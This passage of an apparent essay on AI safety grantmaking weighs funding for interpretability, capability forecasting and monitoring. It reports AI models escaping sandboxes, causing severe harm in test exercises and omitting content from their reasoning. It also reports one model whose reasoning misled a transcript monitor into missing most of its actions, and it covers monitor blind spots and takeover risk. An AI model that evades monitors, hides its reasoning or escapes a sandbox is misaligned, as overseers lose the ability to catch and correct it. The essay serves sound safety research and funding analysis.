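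The warning now looks justified. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

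Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI tested this by giving models explicit instructions, and has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic gave the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's incident, the reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had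 done.

The practical answer is to run one monitor with access to the model's reasoning and another without it, and to investigate when either raises an alarm. This costs more and produces more false alarms. It also won't catch a harmful action that looks innocent when the transcript contains no sign of the motive. White-box tools would be most useful in those cases.

### The value of more detection and more repair

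A funder should estimate the success rates of detection and repair separately. The two rates multiply, so the same percentage-point gain helps more on whichever is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers catch 20% of serious faults before they cause harm and permanently repair half of those, or 10% of the total. Raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would increase that to 15%, while raising the repair rate by ten points would increase it only to 12%.

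In the theory of impact for detection, lasting repair looked like the weakest step. The incidents suggest that early detection is at least as weak, since pre-release audits missed the problem completely and real-time monitors didn't cover them. Detection failures also made repair worse. Anthropic had training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that a job was impossible instead of getting round an obstacle. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Staff found that version more usable, and alignment tests showed only a small deterioration, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake, and better tests might have prevented it.

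However, more of the same tests on the same models would add little. A detection grant would be better spent on unfamiliar settings, such as impossible tasks, runs of thousands of steps and groups of agents, and on experiments that vary how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Monitors also need independent testing on cases their designers have not seen. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour from the incidents, but Anthropic built them after finding out what had happened. Outsiders can do much of this work with open-source auditing tools and open-weight models. Reviewing a company's past transcripts may be even more valuable, but that depends mainly on the company's permission.

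Some of what organisations call repair makes the model's environment safer without changing the model. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and redesigned tests. These changes should prevent a similar incident whatever the model tries to do. They are probably the cheapest protection, but they don't help a customer who gives the same model access to real systems.

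The evidence on repairing models is encouraging but limited. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more of the tasks it had previously left out. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Newer models also did better than Mythos 5 in the rebuilt capture-the-flag exercises, with severe harm in 31% of runs for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, but both did worse than the older Opus 4.6, at 21%. Progress was clearer in simulated coding tasks that tempted models to escape a sandbox. Opus 4.6 tried to escape in 56% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

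These results do not show how long such repairs last. In a study of automated methods for fixing alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the gains lasted through extensive further training on other tasks. It also noted that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure. A research team could test persistence on open-weight models by repairing a fault, training the model on unrelated work and then looking for the fault again in unfamiliar settings. That would be a better use of a grant for repair research than another demonstration that bad training causes bad behaviour. Until such results exist, funders should credit a repair only with reducing risk in the model its developers tested.

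## Correct for side effects, company research and automation

A first estimate of a grant's value usually counts only the intended benefit and assumes everyone else's plans stay the same. In the invented comparison of two $10 million projects, the interpretability project reduced risk by 0.006 percentage points and the monitoring project by 0.008. Both figures may be too high. The research might help companies build dangerous models sooner, a company might have paid for the same work anyway, or AI systems might soon do it much more cheaply.

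### Side effects on AI progress

Understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked how much this matters for interpretability. They found very few cases in which interpretability had led to more capable models, since most advances came from broad insights and trial and error. But this may only reflect how little interpretability has explained so far. They think a tool's usefulness to people building models is probably proportional to its usefulness for safety. Lucius, one of the researchers they consulted, thinks that reliable alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who could do that could probably design much better models too.

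*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a less hypothetical example. Sustained study of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate one token to another, led to many fundamental improvements. However, the essay counts informal analysis by model builders as interpretability, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of a typical safety grant.

Neel Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that interpretability had done little for either capabilities or alignment, and was far better on balance than most capability work. Stephen Casper, whom they also asked, pointed out that techniques for making models more interpretable often make them perform worse. A commenter added that so few people work on interpretability, compared with capabilities, that publishing must improve safety's relative position. The main question is whether relative progress is enough. Someone wrote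 in another comment that they would prefer a world where capabilities arrive six months earlier but everyone can easily inspect their models. People who think safety research mainly needs time would reject that trade.

Capability prediction helps AI developers more directly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training) an excellent research tool. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be at that point. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues worried that research on emergence and scaling would advance dual-use capabilities enough to offset its safety benefits. The respondent suggested helping independent or academic researchers work with the newest models, but companies can use a published scaling law no matter who discovers it. A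 better precaution is to publish the forecast and withhold details that would help train a stronger model, although this makes the forecast harder to check.

Forecasting research can also slow AI down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

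Monitoring probably speeds up research less, but it makes AI agents easier to sell, and a company with a good monitor might give its agents more freedom. Some of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also worried that monitoring AI agents overlaps with ordinary surveillance, and wanted funders to favour systems outside direct government control.

#### Subtracting the harm

A funder can estimate the harm by comparing a project with ordinary capability research of the same cost. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose $10 million pays for 50 person-years of work, and the industry spends 50,000 person-years a year on making models more capable. If the interpretability project helped builders as much as ordinary capability research does, it would bring future models forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. If losing a full year of preparation would add 2 percentage points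 of risk, losing a thousandth of a year adds 0.002. The net benefit is then

$$0.006-0.002=0.004\text{ percentage points}$$

This figure is probably pessimistic for most safety projects. A project that helped builders a tenth as much would do 0.0002 of harm, leaving 0.0058 of benefit. But Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publishing decisions to have most of the impact, so the average obscures rare, important cases, and five harmless papers are poor evidence that a major discovery would be harmless too.

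The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have given builders the same help. The benefit of 0.006 already excludes the 40% that would have happened anyway. If 40% of the harm would also have happened anyway, the harm would fall to 0.0012 and the net benefit would rise to 0.0048.

On this basis, tests of existing interpretability tools and probes for known faults need little correction, general theories of how models work need more, and new scaling laws need the most. Forecasts that give dates and harder tests of dangerous abilities help builders less. For monitoring, the funder should ask whether the developer would use the new monitor as a reason to drop another safeguard.

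Researchers disagree about what to do with risky results. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing them to a few trusted people first. Nate Soares, whom they consulted, would prefer a large interpretability community that shared its work only among its members. Nanda thinks that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have chosen another project. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after a review for dual-use risks. Resolution's approach seems best for most grants, because secrecy would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in safety tools.

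### Safety scores that follow general ability

A project can also get credit for progress that larger models would have brought anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a test for this:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, and used it to give each model a capability score. This combination explained about 71% of the variation.
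3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. A higher safety score always meant a safer model.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
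| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A company could raise the first three scores by training a larger model, then present the improvement as safety progress. But sycophancy was worse in more capable models, so general progress seemed unlikely to solve it. This gives funders a reason to pay for work on sycophancy. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so somebody should repeat the test before relying on the exact numbers.

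Supporters of work on a benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can reply that a method may still improve safety beyond what a larger model would bring. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while another calibration measure had only 20.1%. But they accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. A grant applicant should therefore apply the method to one model and show that the model's safety score rises by more than its general ability would explain.

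A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly. The test also does not measure whether research on a benchmark speeds up AI. It is most useful for work on unexpected behaviour, where many projects report a safety score. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by giving the same auditor model different tools, because a more capable auditor would find more faults regardless of its tools. The test does not suit capability forecasting, which is about general ability.

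### What companies would do anyway

Companies pay for some safety research because it is commercially useful. Amodei mentions assessments where the law requires decisions to be explainable, and scientific uses such as understanding the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein sequences. Customers who give agents access to their systems want monitors, and developers need forecasts to plan training. Regulation can also lead companies to fund safety research. If the European Union adopted the proposed forecasting requirement, AI providers would have to do some forecasting even without a grant.

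A grant still has some value if it gets the work done earlier. Let $p$ be the chance that a company would do the same work, $d$ the delay in years before it did, and $T$ the number of years for which the result is useful. The share of the benefit that depends on the grant is

$$c=1-p+p\,\frac{d}{T}$$

The invented estimate for the monitoring project put this share at 40%. That would be right if a company had an 80% chance of doing the work a year later and the method were useful for four years. The head start raises the share from 20% to 40%, so a funder who ignored it would undervalue the project by half.

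Companies can change their behaviour quickly. Kaplan says they rarely share pretraining loss data, but OpenAI published its trend in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December. A funder who had planned to pay outsiders to estimate those trends could now spend the money on something else.

Companies have less reason to look for unwelcome results. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may benefit from understating a model's abilities to meet regulatory standards, so the major companies may underinvest in detecting hidden capabilities. Anthropic has done some of this work, but a philanthropist will probably add more by funding it than by funding research that improves products.

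#### Access and independence

Companies are best placed to do projects that need internal access, which a grant can't buy. Other projects are valuable mainly because an independent team does them. Regulators have more reason to believe that a model is safe when that conclusion comes from someone with nothing to gain than when it comes from the model's own company.

METR needed both access and independence for its assessment of Anthropic. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing evidence. A funder could require similar terms before paying for an assessment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'.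 That access would make it more useful to fund assessors whom Anthropic does not pay.

Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models and a better view of training. They stayed independent partly because they may need to warn people loudly that alignment is difficult. They also think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

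| Area | Companies already have reasons to fund | Outside money probably adds more to |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Diagnosing faults and explaining decisions | Independent tests of tools, and approaches companies neglect |
| Emergent capabilities | Scaling laws for planning training | Public tests of dangerous abilities, and outside assessments |
| Unexpected behaviour | Monitors for their own products | Incident investigations, and searches for hidden abilities |

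### Funders with a stake in the result

Safety research that is independent of a company's management can still have a conflict of interest if the company's owners fund it. OpenAI already contributes to the Alignment Project, and much of the field's expected new money would come from AI shares. Some donors would therefore lose money if safety researchers found a serious fault in a leading model.

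There is a good case for accepting this money. OpenAI argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and beneficial, and it wants to support approaches outside the leading companies. Without these donors, some projects would have no funding. The conflict of interest is also small when a donor has little to lose from the result, as with a new interpretability method for open-weight models.

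It is much larger for incident investigations. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, which analysed the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI and depends on Coefficient Giving. Most of Coefficient's money so far has not come from AI companies, so the concern is about future funding, and the example isn't evidence that Redwood softened its findings. A donor could have an effect without censoring anything, because a team hoping to renew its grant might choose a less awkward question.

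If the conflict lowered the chance that somebody acts on the monitoring project's findings from 80% to 60%, the project's value would fall from 0.008 to 0.006 percentage points. That equals the interpretability project's value before the deduction for side effects. These figures are also invented, but they show that a moderate conflict could remove the monitoring project's whole advantage.

Casper suggests that people who do risky research should be "divested from potential windfalls". A similar rule would have donors sell their shares in a company before funding an investigation of it. Donors who won't sell can at least commit the money for several years, let an independent panel choose the recipients and guarantee the right to publish. Having several funders, as in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, protects a team if one withdraws. Resolution began with only one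 funder. But having several offers little protection against a conflict of interest they all share.

### What to leave to automated research

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work. Even if 26% is too high, the increase is large enough to affect which projects people should start now.

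The argument for changing priorities begins with the premise that AI will soon do a lot of safety research cheaply. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Gaugr, a blog that summarises Anthropic's report, the agents closed 97% of the gap between baseline and best possible performance, in 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. This result makes the premise plausible for projects whose results can be clearly scored, but success on one well-defined problem doesn't establish that AI can do safety research in general.

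If AI will soon be able to do a project cheaply, paying people to do it now mainly gets the result sooner. The formula for company research applies here, with AI doing the later work. As an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance that AI will do a project in two years, and the result would be useful for five years from now. The grant accounts for 58% of the benefit. If a company would be the one to use AI for the work, the funder should make a single deduction, not one for company research and another for automation.

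The next premise is that AI will take over some kinds of research much later than others. Quick experiments with clear scores are easy to automate. Research is harder to automate when it depends on seeing how the next generation of models behaves, because more computing power can't remove the wait, or when it has no reliable score, because mistakes are hard to catch. Resolution makes the same point about work that depends on research taste, which is experienced scientists' judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. If such a project has a 20% chance of being automated in two years, the grant accounts for 88% of the benefit. An easily automated project would have to be about one and a half times as valuable to match it.

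Finally, people need some results before they can trust automated research at all. If an AI system might be making subtle mistakes or sabotaging its work, its assurance that the work is sound isn't enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, the project now takes 28 days, 20 of which are human work. Doubling the speed of the human work would save ten days, while doubling the AI's speed again would save only four.

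If these premises hold, people should favour research that is slow, hard to check or needed before anyone can trust automation. The best counterargument is that early human work sets the direction and standards for automated research. In Anthropic's experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. With a bad rubric, the agents could have scored highly without learning anything useful. Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and want to record expert judgements so that models can learn from them. A project that AI could soon do may therefore still be worth doing now, as an example for models to learn from.

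This reply is right about standards, but it justifies only some ordinary research. The first few careful audits of a new kind can teach both people and models what a good audit looks like, but the fiftieth probably adds little. The case for human direction could also weaken. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in a test using difficult points from real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing a step within an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. For now, people should still choose the problems and decide what counts as success.

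A more serious objection is that automation might arrive too late. Resolution is investing heavily in it, but its founders are not confident that it will work in time, even if the models aren't scheming. If the whole field postponed ordinary research and automation then fell short, nobody would have done the work. That is a reason to reduce funding for easily automated projects rather than end it. Funders can also pay teams to test what AI can already do. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the organisation encourages grantees to consider larger computing budgets, which would help with these tests.

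Interpretability researchers should spend less time identifying and describing features, and more time finding cases where they know what a model believes, so that they can test their tools. Capability forecasters can leave most curve fitting to AI and concentrate on long, realistic tasks. For unexpected behaviour, AI can read most of the transcripts, but people need to decide which actions are unacceptable and check a sample of the AI's verdicts. The most urgent projects are probably those that test whether monitors can catch mistakes and sabotage by AIs doing research, because every other area will depend on those monitors as its work is automated.

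## Divide money and researchers among the areas

After correcting for side effects, company research and automation, a funder knows roughly what one project is worth. Dividing a budget is harder because each grant to an area slightly reduces the value of the next grant there.

### A worked budget

All the numbers in this budget are invented. Funders have $50 million in new money to divide among the three areas. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar given to an area is the area's weight (importance multiplied by tractability) divided by the money it already has.

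| Area | Money already there | Weight | Value of the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $60 million | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| Capability prediction | $10 million | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Behaviour detection | $30 million | 0.40 | 0.013 |

If $x_i$ is the money an area already has and $g_i$ is its new grant, the funders want to make this total as large as possible:

$$\sum_i w_i\ln(x_i+g_i),\qquad \sum_i g_i=50,\quad g_i\ge 0$$

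The answer takes five steps:

1. Add the new money to the old, which gives $150 million.
2. Multiply $150 million by each weight to get the ideal totals: $52.5 million for interpretability, $37.5 million for prediction and $60 million for detection.
3. Leave out interpretability, which already has more than its ideal total. Nobody can take the extra back.
4. Divide the other $90 million between prediction and detection in proportion to their weights. Prediction should have $34.6 million and detection $55.4 million.
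5. Subtract what they already have. Prediction gets $24.6 million of new money, detection gets $25.4 million and interpretability gets nothing.

After these grants, the next $1 million would be worth 0.0072 in prediction or detection but only 0.0058 in interpretability, so moving money to interpretability would lower the total. Interpretability has a higher weight than prediction, but extra money is worth less there because the area is crowded.

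Suppose the funders become more optimistic about interpretability and raise its weight to 0.50, scaling the others down to 0.19 and 0.31. The split becomes $15.0 million for interpretability, $18.8 million for prediction and $16.2 million for detection. Interpretability gets nothing below a weight of 0.40, and each 0.01 above that adds $1.5 million. No survey or experiment so far could distinguish a weight of 0.38 from one of 0.42.

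A wrong split reduces the result much less than these swings suggest. The next table compares several ways of dividing the $50 million, showing each result as a percentage of the best the money could achieve.

| Interpretability / prediction / detection ($ million) | If interpretability's weight is 0.35 | If it is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 24.6 / 25.4 | 100% | 95% |
| 15.0 / 18.8 / 16.2 | 93% | 100% |
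| 16.7 / 16.7 / 16.7 | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 50 / 0 / 0 | 38% | 68% |
| 0 / 50 / 0 | 81% | 77% |
| 0 / 0 / 50 | 71% | 67% |

Funders who pick the wrong one of the first two splits lose 5% or 7%, and even an equal three-way split does well. They lose much more by giving everything to one area, especially the most crowded one. It therefore makes more sense to check the estimates for large errors than to argue about the second decimal place of a weight. These results assume logarithmic returns. If returns diminish more slowly, funders lose more by choosing the wrong area.

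The split also depends on the estimate of existing spending. If AI companies are spending an undisclosed $10 million more on prediction, the new money for prediction should fall from $24.6 million to $18.5 million, and the difference should go to detection.

### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, money is perfectly divisible, but a real team needs a minimum number of people. Under the original weights, a single funder with $10 million should in theory give $9.2 million to prediction and $0.8 million to detection. If the smallest useful detection team costs $2 million (also an invented figure), the funder has to give detection either $2 million or nothing. Either choice loses less than 1% of the value. A small funder therefore needn't worry much about rounding and should fund one team properly.

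The areas also depend on each other, but the allocation model adds up their three benefits as if they were separate. Suppose a behavioural test catches a fault 60% of the time when the AI being tested doesn't suspect a test and 10% of the time when it does, and the AI suspects a test in 80% of cases. The test then catches 20% of faults. If interpretability researchers could halve the rate of suspicion by steering the AI, the same test would catch 40%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how interpretability could double the value of detection work without a new test. Such a project counts as detection, so the budget can pay for it even when interpretability as an area gets nothing.

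#### Checks that fail together

According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Neel Nanda argues that no single approach will guarantee alignment. He favours the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which people layer several imperfect safeguards and hope the holes don't line up.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three checks misses 30% of faults. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same fault only 2.7% of the time:

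$$0.3\times0.3\times0.3=0.027$$

If all three have the same blind spot, they miss 30% together, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 10% of faults get past every check for one shared reason, such as the model recognising a test, and the checks are independent for the rest. Each of the three checks still misses 30% of faults, but together they now miss about 11%. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce this only to 10.2%. A worse check, which misses half of all faults but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 5.5%. A funder choosing between two detection projects should therefore ask which faults each would catch that existing checks miss, as well as how many it would catch in total.

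In the Mythos 5 incident, for example, the monitor that read the model's reasoning missed most of what the monitor without access to the reasoning flagged, so another monitor that relied on the reasoning would have added very little. Researchers could measure such overlaps by running several checks on the same set of faulty models and recording which faults each check missed. This would be cheap to fund, and useful because separate success rates don't show whether the checks miss the same faults.

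### One best bet or several

A small funder has a good reason to concentrate its money on one area. Giving $1 million to an area that already has $30 million hardly changes the value of the next dollar there, so if that area was the best choice for the first dollar, it is probably still the best for the last. Other funders already diversify the field's spending. Concentrating also lets a funder learn one subject well enough to recognise a bad proposal.

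Some funders concentrate their money because of what they believe about the risk. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* argues that unaligned superintelligence is the default outcome of current AI development and would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. The grantmaker therefore funds only work that might delay or prevent this, including technical research ambitious enough that it might still apply to strongly superintelligent systems. A monitor that works only on today's agents would probably not qualify. If this premise is right, spreading money across less serious risks would waste most of it.

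Others favour projects that might fail but would achieve a lot if they succeeded. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund compares its approach to that of a venture capital firm, which expects most of its start-ups to fail and a few to pay for the rest. A funder who does this still needs to support many projects. If ten independent projects each had a 10% chance of success (an invented figure), there would be a 35% chance that all ten failed. If all ten depended on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 90%.

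The case for spreading money across areas is much stronger for a large funder. Its grants are big enough to noticeably reduce the value of the next dollar in an area, and its mistakes affect the whole field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, estimates that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some broad groups of projects. If Coefficient misjudges an area, few other funders can make up the difference.

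Uncertainty alone doesn't justify giving every worldview its own budget. Suppose a funder only wants the highest expected value and thinks interpretability's weight is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.50. The best choice is then to average the two sets of weights, which gives interpretability $3.75 million of the $50 million.

Averaging people's views is less attractive when they disagree about what counts as success. Evan Hubinger and Ajeya Cotra, for example, disagreed about whether safety requires ruling out deception. A small grant based on the average of their views might be too little for the ambitious programme Hubinger's view calls for, and more than Cotra's view would justify.

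The funder could instead give $25 million each to two grantmakers, one who thinks the weight should be 0.35 and one who thinks it should be 0.50. If neither considers the other's grants, interpretability gets only $2.5 million and prediction gets $29 million, because both try to fill the same funding gap. If each takes the other's grants into account, interpretability gets $15 million. The grantmaker keener on interpretability would have chosen the same amount with the whole budget, because the other can refuse to fund interpretability but can't cancel those grants.

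When grantmakers have separate budgets, an area's funding depends most on the grantmaker who likes it most. This keeps unpopular approaches funded, which is useful when the majority is wrong, but one overoptimistic grantmaker can also keep a weak programme going for years. Separate budgets work best if the grantmakers share their plans and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

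### Should the money go to advocacy instead?

Some people would rather spend the next $50 million on persuading governments. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research.

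The CeSIA essay's best evidence is that companies don't use the precautions already available to them. When the non-profit SaferAI rated companies' risk management, the top company scored 35%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 59%, without any new research. Industry also gets much more access to politicians. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

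Advocacy helps get companies and governments to act on results, which is a weak step in all three theories of impact. In the earlier invented comparison, if a law raised the chance of somebody using the interpretability method from 50% to 80%, that project's value would rise from 0.006 to 0.0096 percentage points, above the monitoring project's 0.008. According to the essay, AI will speed up research more than it speeds up consensus between people, so the shortage of political will should become relatively worse.

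Some of the essay's other numbers are less persuasive. It counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States, but these researchers work in AI governance, so the ratio doesn't show whether interpretability or monitoring has too many people. The essay also reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation mentioned "takeover". A reader had an AI model check the submissions and found that about 7% raised loss of control or similar concerns in other words. The essay's author replied that fewer than 1% discussed extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That is probably true, but officials had heard more about the problem than the original figure implied.

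Ryan Greenblatt claimed the largest benefit, estimating a 45% risk of AI takeover if the world tries about as hard as it does now and 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He later raised the second figure to 19%. That is still a reduction of 26 percentage points, but it comes partly from giving technical researchers more time and getting companies to apply their results, so research deserves some of the credit.

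This is also the best reply to the objection. Advocates need something specific to ask for, which Amodei thought interpretability could not yet offer, and they need evidence. The CeSIA essay's author uses one study of misaligned agents in every presentation to policymakers, and grants that the release of Claude Mythos Preview may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society organisations together. A commenter doubted that current best practices would be enough even if everyone followed them. The author replied that people would find out by following them, which is reasonable, but someone then has to do the research to interpret the results.

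Advocacy can fail too. Ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and a rushed law could make the wrong rules hard to change. But advocacy can also achieve a lot for the cost of one salary. One person from the campaign group ControlAI organised a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence. A funder who can legally pay for such work should probably set aside some money for it. Many charitable funders can't do so freely, because United States tax law limits how much charities may lobby. The rest of the budget should favour research that helps a government write or enforce a rule, such as independent tests of monitors.

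### Match people to work

Unlike money, researchers aren't interchangeable. The best person for a job may also be the best person for a more important one, which is why economists distinguish absolute from comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than other people would.

Suppose Ines and Karl can each spend a year testing interpretability tools or testing monitors (the numbers are invented).

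| Researcher | Tool tests in a year | Monitor tests in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 6 |
| Karl | 4 | 2 |

Ines is faster at both kinds of test, but Karl has the comparative advantage in interpretability. In the time Ines takes to complete a monitor test, she could complete one tool test, whereas Karl could complete two in the time a monitor test takes him. If Ines works only on monitors and Karl only on tools, they complete six monitor tests and four tool tests in a year. If Karl works on monitors instead, Ines has to spend two-thirds of her year on tools to complete the same four tool tests, and together they complete only four monitor tests.

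Personal fit can justify working in a crowded area when the work there is moderately less valuable than work elsewhere, but not when it is much less valuable. If a monitor test is worth one and a half tool tests, Ines should test monitors and Karl should test tools. If a monitor test is worth three tool tests, both should test monitors, because Karl's two monitor tests would be worth more than his four tool tests.

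Nanda's advice to newcomers follows similar reasoning. According to Wiblin's summary, mechanistic interpretability is "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". The summary attributes this to the romance of understanding alien minds, better teaching materials than in newer safety fields, and beginners needing less computing power than in most machine learning research. Nanda's view is somewhat more credible because he would benefit from more applicants to his own team. It is an impression from July 2025, but it agrees with the staffing counts.

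In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda says that AI safety needs many more people, including in interpretability, and that his estimate of the expected value of interpretability work has not fallen much. But he thinks too large a share of the interpretability field is trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and that people overestimate how easily researchers can switch subfields. Someone who loves short feedback loops might be excellent at interpretability and mediocre elsewhere, and Nanda would be sad to see such a person fail to get into AI control without having tried interpretability. He thinks people with no strong preference should choose a more neglected subfield. He advises newcomers to try several subfields and apply widely, because people judge their own fit badly.

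Switching areas may be easier for experienced researchers than it sounds. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the skills and tools of mechanistic interpretability transfer well to important, neglected problems outside the field's traditional scope. The team chooses its problems by comparative advantage. One of Nanda's former students has moved to AI control at Redwood Research. A funder who wants more detection work could therefore offer interpretability researchers a new problem instead of waiting for new specialists to be trained.

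### Shortages that money doesn't quickly cure

The worked budget gives prediction $24.6 million. If each person cost $200,000 a year, an invented figure, spending that in one year would require 123 new people. That is more than Arb Research's highest estimate of the area's current staff, though people who test particular capabilities could help. If prediction could spend only $10 million this year, the formula would allocate $39.3 million of the rest to detection and $0.7 million to interpretability. The calculated result would be about 8% worse than the original plan's, and the actual result would be worse still if detection teams couldn't hire that quickly either. Spreading the grants over several years would usually be better than rushing to spend them.

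#### Mentors and research leads

The scarcest people are those who can supervise others. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to train them. Since each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, many organisations hire only those who can work almost independently from the start. The report summarises impressions, and MATS benefits if people value training programmes, but the shortage it describes fits Nanda's remark that teams can grow only so fast.

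The supply of junior researchers is large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If half of 2,000 fellows took research jobs and each senior researcher could supervise five of them (both figures are invented), the field would need 200 more supervisors that year. The review's evidence comes from a small number of organisations, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving, so it may not reflect what other employers need.

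A grant can't give researchers ten years of experience, but it can help those who have it use their time better. Research managers help juniors plan and finish projects and, according to the review, don't have to be great researchers themselves. Hiring one could free a senior scientist to do the part of mentoring that requires scientific judgement. Employers told MATS that they would trust structured evaluations from mentors they know far more than ordinary academic references, so these evaluations would reduce the time they spend choosing between candidates.

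AI may worsen the shortage before easing it. Senior engineers get more from AI coding tools because they notice bad designs that juniors often accept. The organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most now want people who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but a majority of the technical organisations expect people who can create a new agenda to become more valuable within two years. A newcomer choosing a first project in 2026 should therefore look for one that teaches judgement about which questions to ask, rather than another variation of a known experiment.

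#### Computing power and access

Money can buy computing power, but not always enough. Beginners in interpretability can do useful work with little computing power, but Nanda's team needed about as much as it took to train GPT-3, and 20 petabytes of storage, to make its SAEs for Gemma 2. Few outside teams could afford that, but they can use the SAEs because they are public. A funder may get more from paying one team to build and share such a resource than from paying ten teams to build small versions.

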